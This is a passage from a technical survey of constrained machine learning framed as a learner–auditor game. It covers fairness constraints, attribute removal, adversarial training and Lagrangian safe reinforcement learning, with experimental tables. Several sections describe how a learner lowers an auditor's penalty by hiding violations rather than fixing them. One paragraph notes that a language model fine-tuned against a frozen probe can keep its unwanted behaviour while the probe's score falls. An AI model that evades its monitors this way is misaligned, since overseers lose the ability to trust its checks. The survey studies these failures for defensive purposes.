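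Low swap regret rules this out, and the proof takes only a few lines. Consider the replacement "move the weight on the error to constraint i and leave the rest alone". Its gain per round is the average of w₀ times the true excess on constraint i, and this cannot be more than the swap regret. Dividing by the average of w₀ turns the gain into the mixture's expected excess on constraint i, so

excess of the mixture on any constraint ≤ swap regret per round / average w₀.

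In the example, the right-hand side is 0.05/0.5 = 0.10, which equals the mixture's excess. With a single constraint, this replacement gains the same amount as always penalising that constraint, so low external regret would be enough.

The guarantee on error is weaker, because the mixture's error is only guaranteed to be close to that of the best model that meets the *smooth* constraints, which are stricter than the true ones. This guarantee is no better than if both players had used the hinge, but in practice the auditor stops penalising a model once it meets the true constraint, so the learner is freer to reduce error.

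To keep its swap regret low, the auditor runs a separate learning rule for each of its m + 1 options. Each rule learns what to play in place of its option, and the auditor then chooses weights on the options that these replacements would leave unchanged. After T rounds, its swap regret is at most 2B√((m + 1) ln(m + 1)/T), where B is the largest possible excess. With four constraints and B = 1, the bound reaches 0.01 after about 320,000 rounds.

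Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, call the outcome a semi-coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over pairs of a model and a set of weights. In practice, this distribution is the record of play. The learner cannot gain much by switching to any one fixed model, and the auditor cannot gain much by replacing each set of weights it chose with another. This condition is weaker than an ordinary equilibrium, in which the two players randomise independently.

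### Shrinking the mixture

After thousands of rounds, the mixture may contain thousands of models, too many to store or test. To shrink it, developers first measure every saved model's error and its true excess on each constraint. They then solve a linear program for the probabilities that give the lowest average error while keeping the average excess on every constraint below a small tolerance. The original mixture is one of the candidates, so the solution can't be worse by these measurements.

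The solution also needs at most m + 1 models. A linear program with T unknown probabilities has an optimal solution at a corner, where at least T conditions hold exactly. One of these is that the probabilities sum to 1, and at most m are constraint limits, so at least T − m − 1 of the probabilities must be zero. In the two-model game from the first section, the program would replace the 105 rounds with an even mixture of A and B, removing the small excess left over from the early rounds.

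Shrinking can also improve a mixture by dropping poor models from early in training. In one experiment, Cotter and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits under four kinds of image corruption and tried to minimise the worst of the four error rates. A uniform mixture of 100 saved models had test errors of 2.0% to 2.2%. The linear program put all the weight on one model, which had errors of 1.6% to 1.7%.

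### Mixtures and single models in practice

On the Adult census data, Cotter and colleagues trained a linear model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Among people who actually earn that much, they required the rate of positive predictions in each of four groups to be at least 95% of the overall rate. Without constraints, the rate for black people was 82% of the overall rate on test data, and the model's error was 14.2%. When both players used the hinge, a mixture of 100 models overshot to 126%, and the error rose to 16.3%. When the auditor instead counted positive predictions directly, the shrunken mixture of three models reached 94.9% on test data, just short of the requirement, and the error stayed at 14.2%.

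The follow-up study by Cotter and colleagues used seven datasets, four of them from Google's own products, each with 1 to 19 constraints on rates. The table gives the test error in percent, followed by how far the worst constraint exceeds its limit, in percentage points. A negative number means the model met all its constraints with room to spare.

| Dataset | No constraints | Mixture (swap regret) | Best single model (swap regret) | Last iterate (swap regret) | Mixture (external regret) |
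|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 9.4 / 1.5 | 9.5 / 0.2 | 9.3 / −0.4 | 9.5 / −0.4 | 9.5 / −0.2 |
| Adult | 14.3 / 5.6 | 14.3 / 5.6 | 14.4 / 1.5 | 14.4 / 2.2 | 14.3 / 0.6 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 31.1 / 10.8 | 31.7 / 1.1 | 31.3 / 3.6 | 31.6 / 4.8 | 31.5 / 1.5 |
| Business matching | 15.2 / 23.6 | 19.8 / 9.0 | 17.0 / 17.1 | 19.3 / 8.5 | 20.6 / 7.5 |
| Result thresholding | 35.4 / 3.2 | 35.6 / −0.3 | 35.3 / −0.2 | 35.4 / −0.2 | 35.7 / −0.1 |
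| Map intent | 31.0 / 3.2 | 30.0 / 1.8 | 30.0 / 1.8 | 30.0 / 1.9 | 31.0 / 2.3 |
| Result filtering | 27.6 / 32.3 | 32.4 / 1.3 | 31.9 / 1.6 | 32.0 / 1.2 | 32.4 / 0.7 |

To pick the best single model, Cotter and colleagues ranked all the saved models twice, by training loss and by worst training violation, and took the one whose worse rank was best. On every dataset, this model matched or beat the shrunken mixture on at least one of the two test measures. Although the theory requires a mixture, one well-chosen model often did as well. A developer may prefer a single model anyway, since a mixture's random decisions about loans or jobs are hard to debug and can seem unfair to the people concerned.

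The last iterate is riskier, and it did worse than the best single model on four of the seven datasets. On COMPAS, error and violation kept oscillating during training, as they do in a game with no single-model equilibrium. When both players used the hinge on COMPAS, the last iterate exceeded its limit on the training data by 12.8 points, compared with 11.5 points for a model trained without constraints.

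The experiments offer little support for swap regret. The simpler version with external regret usually had slightly lower test violations and slightly higher error, and it was clearly worse on both only on the map data. The simpler version also used ordinary multipliers instead of weights that sum to 1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of swap regret. Many of the differences are also within sampling error. On COMPAS, with 1,225 test examples, the standard error of the error rate alone is about 1.3 percentage points. Cotter and colleagues recommend either the mixture with swap regret or the best single model with external regret, and advise against using the hinge for both players.

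### Overfitting to the auditor's sample

In the business-matching task, the mixture met every constraint on the training data but exceeded one by 9 points on the test data. The auditor had calculated the rates correctly, but only for people in the training data. Suppose a constraint caps the false positive rate in a small group, and the training data contain 50 members of that group with negative labels. A flexible network can memorise those 50 people and classify them all as negative. The auditor then measures a rate of zero and lowers the penalty, and the learner goes back to reducing error, even though the rate among new members of the group has hardly changed. This is evasion as defined earlier, and it can happen even when the auditor's formula has no flaw.

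The problem is worst when constraints cover few people, as in the business-matching data, which had separate constraints for 16 countries, some with very few examples. On the filtering data, which had 1.3 million training examples, the mixture had no excess in training and an excess of only 1.3 points on test data. Using the hinge for both players can hide the problem, because the hinge is too conservative and so leaves a safety margin. On business matching, it reduced the test excess to 2.8 points but raised the error to 25.4%. Cotter and colleagues advise developers to expect some overfitting and to set stricter limits than they need.

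A more direct remedy is to give the auditor data that the learner never trains on. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) let the learner minimise its loss on a training set while the auditor measures violations on a separate validation set. The two players again have different payoffs, so the method uses the same proxy-Lagrangian game and swap regret. The idea extends work by Woodworth and colleagues (2017), which covered only constraints that equalise error rates. They trained a complicated model on one dataset and then fitted a simple correction on another.

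The validation data now influence the model only through the auditor's weights. The theorem assumes that the learner's oracle always returns the same model for the same weights, and that the auditor's weights are rounded to a grid before the learner sees them. Each grid point then corresponds to one model, and the training data alone determine which. The list of possible models is therefore fixed before anyone looks at the validation set, and an ordinary bound for a finite list applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the violation on the validation set and the true violation is less than

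B · √[(m ln(10C/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2n)].

Here n is the size of the validation set, m is the number of constraints, B is the range of values that a constraint's score can take, C is the largest possible loss, and ε is a target accuracy that sets how fine the grid is. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters in the model. When both players share one dataset, the corresponding bound grows with the complexity of the model family, and for a large network it can be too loose to be useful. With separate datasets, four constraints, B = C = 1, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 validation examples, the gap is at most 4 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 160,000 examples. The bound still depends on the number of constraints, and it would be useless for the subgroup game, which has hundreds of thousands of them.

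A small gap means that the auditor's measurements are accurate, but the model may still violate the constraints. To guarantee that it meets them, Cotter and colleagues need some model to satisfy the constraints with a margin that exceeds several error terms. One of these terms still depends on the complexity of the model family, as does the bound on the learner's error. Splitting the data also leaves the learner with fewer examples.

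The theorems assume either a perfectly repeatable oracle or strongly convex losses, so they don't cover neural networks. Cotter and colleagues therefore ran their experiments with simplified algorithms that have no guarantee, and found that a separate validation set still improved how well the constraints held on new data. That supports the method as a rule of thumb, but the 4-point figure above doesn't apply to neural networks.

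### Why held-out data wear out

The bound does not depend on the number of rounds either, so in theory the auditor can reuse the same validation set indefinitely, as long as the list of models is fixed. But a network trained by gradient descent keeps its parameters from one round to the next, so its current state depends on all the weights the auditor has set so far. The list must then cover every possible sequence of weights, and the bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. In the example with four constraints, it rises from 4 points to about 37 after 100 rounds, which is a worst case but can occur.

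Suppose a classifier may approve at most 30% of people with negative labels, and the held-out set contains 1,000 such people. A learner generates 1,001 rules that approve or refuse each person as if by flipping a coin, so each rule's true approval rate is 50%. The auditor reports each rule's rate on the held-out set, which typically differs from the true rate by 1 or 2 percentage points. If the reported rate is above 50%, the learner swaps the rule's approvals and refusals. It then combines all 1,001 rules by majority vote.

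After the reversals, each rule refuses a held-out person about 51.3% of the time. The vote adds up these small biases toward refusal and approves only about 21% of the held-out people, well below the cap. It still approves 50% of new people. Nearly all of the auditor's 1,001 reports were accurate to within 5 percentage points, but its measurement of the final classifier is off by 29 points. If the learner had fixed all its rules before seeing any report, the chance of any measurement being off by more than about 7.3 points would have been less than 5%.

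The theory of adaptive data analysis, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues set out in 2015, explains the difference. When someone fixes k questions in advance, the largest error grows in proportion to √(ln k / n). When each question can depend on earlier answers, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n), so a held-out set of n examples may be worthless after about n questions. Adding a little random noise to each answer hides the influence of individual examples and raises the limit to roughly n² questions. Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can answer far more than n² questions if it must handle arbitrary ones. Revealing less in each answer also helps, as in the bias bounty scheme.

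A held-out set can become a less reliable audit when developers train several versions and keep the one that scores best on it. Cotter and colleagues chose their learning rates partly by the worst violation on a validation set. On Adult, the mixture they chose exceeded its limit by 0.2 points on that set and by 5.6 points on the test set. Selection may have contributed to this difference, but chance could also explain it, because the validation set contained only 42 black people with high incomes. On COMPAS, the mixture did better on the test set than on the validation set. Avoiding the problem requires audit data that influence neither training nor the choice between versions. Withheld auditors for language models must meet the same condition.

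## Auditor networks and worst-case inputs trained by gradient descent

The auditors described so far count violations or solve a separate search problem in each round. When the learner is a neural network that processes text or images, the possible violations are often too varied for that, so researchers improve the auditor with small gradient steps instead. One such auditor is a second network trained to predict a protected attribute, such as gender, from the learner's internal representation. Another alters an image slightly to increase the learner's loss as much as possible. Both need far less computation than an exact search, but they may find few violations because the search was poor.

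### Hiding an attribute from a second network

A text classifier usually has two parts. An encoder h turns the text x into a list of numbers h(x), and a small classifier c predicts the task label y from those numbers. If no classifier could predict the protected attribute z from h(x) better than chance, the decisions would carry no information about z either. Adversarial removal pursues this constraint by adding an auditor network that tries to make the prediction:

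- the auditor minimises L(auditor(h(x)), z);
- the encoder and classifier minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − λ · L(auditor(h(x)), z).

L is the cross-entropy loss, which is largest when a network is confident and wrong. Developers choose λ in advance, so, unlike the multiplier in earlier games, it does not rise while the violation continues.

In 2015, Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced the gradient reversal layer, which allows the encoder, task predictor and auditor to be updated in one pass. The layer sits between the encoder and the auditor. It leaves the encoder's output unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the auditor's gradient by −λ on the backward pass. With step size η, the auditor's parameters change by −η∇L_attribute and the encoder's by −η(∇L_task − λ∇L_attribute). The auditor takes one step for each step of the encoder, so it may never reach its best response to the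 current encoder.

### The test with a freshly trained auditor

A simple way to test an encoder is to freeze it after training and train a new auditor on its output. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, did this with encoders trained on about 160,000 tweets. The encoders predicted either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the author's gender, age group and race, with dialect standing in for race. Each attribute was evenly split, so guessing was right 50% of the time.

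After 50 passes through the sentiment data, the training auditor identified race with 49.0% accuracy, about as accurate as guessing. But a fresh auditor with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. In all four settings, the training auditor ended near 50% and the fresh one did better.

| Task | Attribute | Task accuracy, without / with removal | Fresh auditor's accuracy, without / with removal |
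|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 67.4% / 64.7% | 64.5% / 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 81.2% / 81.5% | 71.5% / 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 77.5% / 75.6% | 60.1% / 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 74.7% / 72.5% | 59.4% / 57.3% |

Adversarial training therefore removed more than half of the readable information about race in the first setting, but very little of the information about gender. On tweets not used in training, the fresh auditor's accuracy for race rose to 59.7%. Fresh auditors also recovered the attributes from the training tweets, with accuracies of 58% to 64%, so Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the possibility that the encoder had just memorised how to hide the attribute in its training examples.

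An auditor can average 50% accuracy even when the attribute can be recovered from the encoder's output. Let the attribute z be +1 or −1, let the encoder output h = s·z, and let the auditor guess the sign of a·h. The auditor is right whenever a and s have the same sign, so its updates increase a·s, while the encoder's updates decrease it. With small gradient steps, a moves in proportion to s, and s moves in proportion to −a, so the pair (a, s) circles around zero and the auditor is right for half of each cycle. But anyone with a few labelled outputs can recover z from h perfectly, except at the instants when s is zero.

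Neither player has any regret over a full cycle in this example, and the theorem from the first section holds. A mixture of all the encoders would hide z from anyone who didn't know which encoder had produced a given output. But developers release only one encoder, and a new auditor can train on it.

It is unclear how much of the gap in the tweet experiments came from this kind of lag. Elazar and Goldberg tried resetting the auditor's weights at intervals and giving it a head start over the encoder, but neither helped more than their other remedies. They also found that the tweets whose authors' race could still be predicted contained rarer words, which suggests that the encoder had received too few updates on those words to disguise them.

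Stronger auditors helped, but not reliably. With five auditors at once, recovery of race from the sentiment encoder fell to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn its task. Widening the auditor from 300 to 8,000 hidden units cut recovery of gender from 58.5% to 55.4% but raised recovery of age to 59.8%, slightly more than with no removal.

### Removing attributes without training an auditor

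Gradient reversal is still in use, and testing it with a separate classifier still reveals its limits. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, a 2026 study of models that predict age, the predictions of the auditor used in training became less and less correlated with the hidden attributes, but logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, could still recover a considerable amount of information about them afterwards. Incomplete removal can still be useful. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) reports that adversarial debiasing gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy than deleting biased features, and lowered the accuracy of three image classifiers by between 0.7% and 1.3%.

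Much recent work replaces the auditor network with a formula. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) describe removing a concept so that nonlinear classifiers cannot recover it as largely an open problem. Their method projects the representations onto a smaller space where the groups' distributions are as similar as possible, as measured by a distance computed directly from samples.

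Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a measure of statistical dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. For a batch of n examples, one estimate of it is

HSIC = trace(KHLH)/n².

K records how similar each pair of representations is, L does the same for the attribute, and H subtracts the averages. The result is large if people with similar representations tend to share the attribute. It also equals the result of searching a large family of smooth functions for any correlation between the representation and the attribute. With a suitable similarity measure, its value for the whole population is zero only if the two are independent. Computing the formula performs the auditor's search exactly for each batch, so there is no auditor network that could fall behind the learner.

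On three text datasets with fine-tuned encoders, the best of the earlier methods still let classifiers predict the attribute with accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. The earlier methods included one that trains an adversary. Akbari and colleagues brought this accuracy close to chance for several kinds of nonlinear classifier. Their method loses more task accuracy when the sample is skewed, for instance when most of the happy tweets come from one group, partly because the sample then gives a biased estimate of the true dependence.

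*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) combines the HSIC penalty with a decoder, a network that has to rebuild the original representation from the cleaned one and the protected attribute. Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, the cleaned representation doesn't need to contain it. The paper proves that if the decoder rebuilds the original perfectly and the cleaned representation is independent of the attribute, no classifier can recover the attribute from the cleaned representation and no other information is lost. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of all the other information in the text. It describes an ideal end state that training on a finite sample may not reach.

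In a test on short biographies, 53.7% of which described men, newly trained classifiers identified gender with about 56% accuracy after the removal of gender information. Other classifiers still identified the person's profession about 74% of the time, compared with 56% to 61% for Akbari and colleagues' method at the same level of leakage. With representations from a Llama model, accuracy for gender was about 63%.

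Weaker classifiers would underestimate the leakage, so Simai and colleagues used classifiers with five hidden layers, trained each one three times and reported the highest accuracy. However, they also trained each removal model five times and reported the run with the best balance of leakage and task accuracy, as measured by those same classifiers. The classifiers were fresh, but they were not withheld auditors, because they helped to choose which run was reported.

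### Worst-case images

In adversarial training for images, the auditor changes the input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the learner's problem as

minimise over θ: the average over images (x, y) of max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y).

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y is the correct label and δ is the change to the image. The set S contains all changes that move no pixel value by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and people barely notice changes that small. The constraint is that no change in S should make the network misclassify the image.

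The fast gradient sign method, the search that needs the least computation, takes a single step. It calculates whether raising each pixel value would increase or reduce the loss, then moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases it. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, this would find the worst change exactly. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and trimming any change larger than ε. It usually starts from a random point in S.

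The learner then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. A theorem by John Danskin justifies this step when the search finds the exact worst change and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds here, because the search is approximate and common network components have kinks. Partial reassurance comes from an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found the final losses tightly clustered. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much worse changes, although rare worse changes could still exist.

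The CIFAR-10 network, trained against a seven-step attack, classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 50.0% under the seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack, so accuracy under the training attack slightly overestimated its robustness. On MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits, accuracy was 98.8% on unaltered images and 89.3% under the strongest attack. Small networks sometimes learned only to give every image the same label, which no attack can change. Similarly, a subgroup auditor cannot find a violation in a classifier that treats everyone identically.

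### Resisting one step and failing against many

The one-step attack is appealing because a seven-step attack takes several times as much computation. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks against several versions of the one-step attack and tested them with a 50-step attack from ten random starts.

| Training attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the 50-step attack | Training time (minutes) |
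|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
| One step of 8 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| One step of 10 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| One step of 16 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

The first network resisted the attack used to train it but had no robustness against the stronger one. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. It happens suddenly. In the training run that *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes, accuracy against the one-step attack jumped just as accuracy against a ten-step attack collapsed. The paper also found the problem with a different one-step attack.

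Suppose, for example, that a single pixel may change by up to 8 in either direction, and that the network's loss rises until the change reaches 4, then falls almost to zero at 8. A one-step attack that starts at zero jumps up the slope to 8 and misses the peak. An attack with steps of 2 reaches the peak on its second step. A random start also helps, because a step of 8 from −4 lands on the peak. But a step of 16 reaches the edge from every starting point, which matches the zero in the table. Wong and colleagues found that the changes that fooled their collapsed networks tended to lie between zero and the limit, a range the one-step attack had never tested.

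They concluded that defenders can train against a weak attack, provided it covers the whole permitted range. Their results partly support this, since a random start recovered most of the robustness of seven-step training in less than a fifth of the time. They also showed that a developer can catch the collapse by running a five-step attack on one small batch of training images after each pass through the data, and stopping training when accuracy drops.

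### What a weak search lets through

Attribute removal and adversarial training fail for a similar reason. The learner is penalised only for the violations the auditor finds, so it can lower the penalty either by obeying the constraint or by making violations harder to find. Published defences against altered images have often made errors harder to find instead of preventing them, and failed against attacks adapted to them.

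The image auditor starts again on every image, so it cannot lag behind the learner, but a single step is too short a search. The attribute auditor trains for as long as the learner does, but its weights always reflect earlier versions of the encoder. Longer searches help the image auditor, and formulas such as HSIC avoid the attribute auditor's lag.

The same issue arises when developers fine-tune language models against probes, small classifiers that detect a behaviour from a model's internal activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen probes with probes that researchers update or retrain after each change to the model. A frozen probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues.

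### One-step training in 2026

One-step training remains prone to collapse. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded a network whose accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass through the data. In a rerun with more frequent snapshots, accuracy against the same attack fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Robustness measured with a three-step attack rose to 86% during the collapse, so that measurement gave no warning.

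Pan then blended the weights of the collapsed network with a running average of its earlier weights, which was still robust. Along the path from the average to the collapsed network, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. The collapsed network didn't have a lower training loss. A learner can therefore drift into evasion without lowering its training loss, if the loss barely changes along the way and nothing pulls the weights back.

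Pan's remedy is to test the network on held-out images with a ten-step attack after each pass, and to reset the weights to their running average if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best. The method also penalises differences between the network's outputs for altered and unaltered images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets and none of four did with them, although four runs are too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. The timing of the reset was critical in one run, where a threshold of 10 points delayed it by one pass and final accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%.

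The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| One step, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| Many steps | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| Many steps, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |
| One step, Pan's penalty and resets | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |

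For each run, the developers kept the version that did best against a ten-step attack on held-out images, which is why even plain one-step training scores well above zero. Pan's method matches or slightly beats many-step training in about half the time. The resets explain only part of this, because they never occurred on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. Averaging the weights also added more to the score of many-step training than the longer search added to that of one-step training with a random start. Even the best of these networks misclassify about half of attacked CIFAR-10 images, so they are far from meeting the constraint.

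The ten-step test determines both when to reset the weights and which version to keep, so it is now part of training. It can also fail to detect a collapse. In one failed run of the underlying method, accuracy on this test stayed high while robustness on the final test images disappeared, and Pan knows of no measurement on the held-out images that would have revealed the collapse.

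## Lagrange multipliers as auditors in safe reinforcement learning

A classifier or an encoder makes one decision per example, but a reinforcement learner makes a long series of decisions, such as a robot's motor commands, and each one affects the situation it faces next. The auditor is usually a single multiplier that rises or falls with the cost measured in recent episodes, which is much simpler than a second network or a search for the worst input.

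### Constrained Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, the learner observes a state at each step, picks an action and receives a reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The learner's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, adds a cost for each step and a limit d on the total:

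maximise J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d.

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. E is the average over the randomness in the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's response. Experiments often sum costs without discounting over an episode of fixed length. If each step in contact with an obstacle has a cost of 1, a limit of 25 allows a robot to touch obstacles in an average of 25 steps per 1,000-step episode.

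### The primal-dual loop

The Lagrangian is J_R − λ(J_C − d), with the signs reversed from the earlier formula because the learner now maximises. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, recording rewards and costs.
2. Average the total cost per episode.
3. Update λ by the rule from the first section, with the average cost as the violation and d as the limit.
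4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using reward minus λ times cost as the reward.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation. The code example in *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the SafePO software library, uses a limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001, a step size of 0.035 and a measured cost of 50. Under the plain rule above, the first update gives 0.001 + 0.035 × 25 = 0.876. The table continues from there with invented costs. Its last column scores a shortcut that brings 1 more unit of reward and 1 more unit of cost than the policy's average action in the same state. The score is (1 − λ)/(1 + λ). The code divides by 1 + λ to stop a large multiplier from causing huge policy updates.

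| Round | Average cost | Multiplier after the update | Score of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.876 | +0.07 |
| 2 | 40 | 1.401 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 28 | 1.506 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.331 | −0.14 |

Training still slightly favours the shortcut after round 1, but discourages it from round 2 onwards. The multiplier peaks in round 3, when the cost has almost fallen to the limit, because it is a running total of past excess. The policy therefore becomes more cautious than necessary, the multiplier falls, and the cost can climb past the limit again.

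### Why the duality gap is zero

At least in theory, a reinforcement learner doesn't need a mixture to close the duality gap, as the learner did in the first section's game with two models. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition).

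The proof describes each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these shares, so they are linear in the occupation measure. Any blend of two policies' occupation measures is also the occupation measure of some single policy. For an equal blend, this new policy follows each original policy in proportion to how often that policy visits the current state. In a state that policy A visits three times as often as policy B, the new policy follows A three quarters of the time. The constrained problem can therefore be written as a linear program over occupation measures, even though reward is not a concave function of the policy itself.

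As in the two-model game, the margin also limits how large the multiplier needs to be. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, episodes last H steps and some policy has a margin of ξ on every constraint, the best multipliers add up to at most H/ξ. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound. For 1,000 steps and a margin of 10, a ceiling of 100 is enough.

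The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is small if the network can come within a small distance ε of any policy's action probabilities in every state. The bound on the loss is proportional to ε and grows with the size of the multipliers and with how far ahead the policy looks. But they concede that most networks in common use lack this property, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Suppose the best policy for a robot facing a pillar is to pass it on the left or the right with equal probability. A bell curve centred between those two directions would make the robot most likely to steer towards the pillar.

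Their convergence theorem also assumes an approximate oracle, here a training algorithm that comes within a fixed distance δ of the best policy for every multiplier. In a small test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm computed exact best responses, the gap fell to effectively zero. With a single gradient step per round, the gap shrank more slowly, though the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. When the policy had to treat large blocks of the map as one state, the gap grew, and at the coarsest setting the agent never learned a successful route.

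### A problem that no fixed multiplier solves

A zero gap means that the best multiplier gives the right value, but training with that multiplier doesn't necessarily give the right policy. The same four researchers showed this two years later with a small example in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The solution is to flip a fair coin at every step, which puts the agent in each place for exactly one third of its time.

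With multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, a step at the base is worth 1 and a step at each site is worth that site's multiplier. There are only a few cases:

- If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to base as often as it can, which is half the time. The other half isn't enough to give each site a third.
- If the larger multiplier is above 1, the agent goes to a site with that multiplier and stays there forever.
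- If the larger multiplier is exactly 1 and the other is lower, the agent has no reason to visit the less valuable site.
- If both equal 1, every place is worth the same, so every policy is optimal and training has nothing to learn from.

In the last case, every policy has a Lagrangian of 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which equals the share of time that the best permitted policy spends at the base. The gap is therefore zero, but the multipliers don't help in choosing between policies. Such ties are probably common. For any fixed multipliers, at least one optimal policy never randomises, yet constrained problems often require randomising. Both can be true only if several policies tie.

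Adjustable multipliers cycle here, as in the two-model game, and every policy they lead to breaks a constraint. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train one policy that takes the multipliers as an extra input, and keep updating the multipliers while the agent is in use. If some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin and the cost estimates are unbiased, the agent's long-run averages meet every constraint with probability one. Its reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the multiplier's step size. In a simulation, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four respective areas, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

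This suits quotas, where the agent can make up today's shortfall tomorrow. It suits collisions less well, because the agent can still behave unsafely for long stretches and compensate later. It also requires someone to measure the cost throughout deployment. Developers who want to stop measuring have to choose a single policy, but Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantees cover only the mixture of policies.

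### Violations during learning

Most deep-learning tests of these methods derive from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. A robot, ranging from a simple point to a four-legged "Doggo" with 12 joints, moves around an arena towards a goal and incurs a cost when it touches hazards, which often lie in its path. In the original comparison, simple Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate algorithm designed to stay close to the limit at every update.

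The constraint applies to the policy at the end of training, but a robot learning in the real world can do damage long before then. Convergence proofs typically require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so the learner may break the limit for many rounds before the penalty takes full effect. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) concludes that the Lagrangian method may be unsuitable where safety during training is crucial.

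Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the delay as a problem in control engineering. A thermostat that responded only to the running total of past temperature errors would keep heating a room that was already warm enough, and the plain multiplier has the same flaw. In one Doggo task with a cost limit of 200, cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. Their remedy is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard industrial device:

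λ = K_P · (current excess) + K_I · (running total of excess) + K_D · (latest rise in cost),

with λ set to zero if the sum is negative. The K's are fixed gains, and K_I alone gives the plain rule. In the worked example above, keeping K_I at 0.035 and adding K_P = 0.05 would give multipliers of about 2.13, 2.15, 1.66 and 1.08 for the same four costs. The penalty is strong from the first round, and it is already falling by round 3, before the cost reaches the limit. The derivative term can raise the penalty while the cost is still below the limit but climbing.

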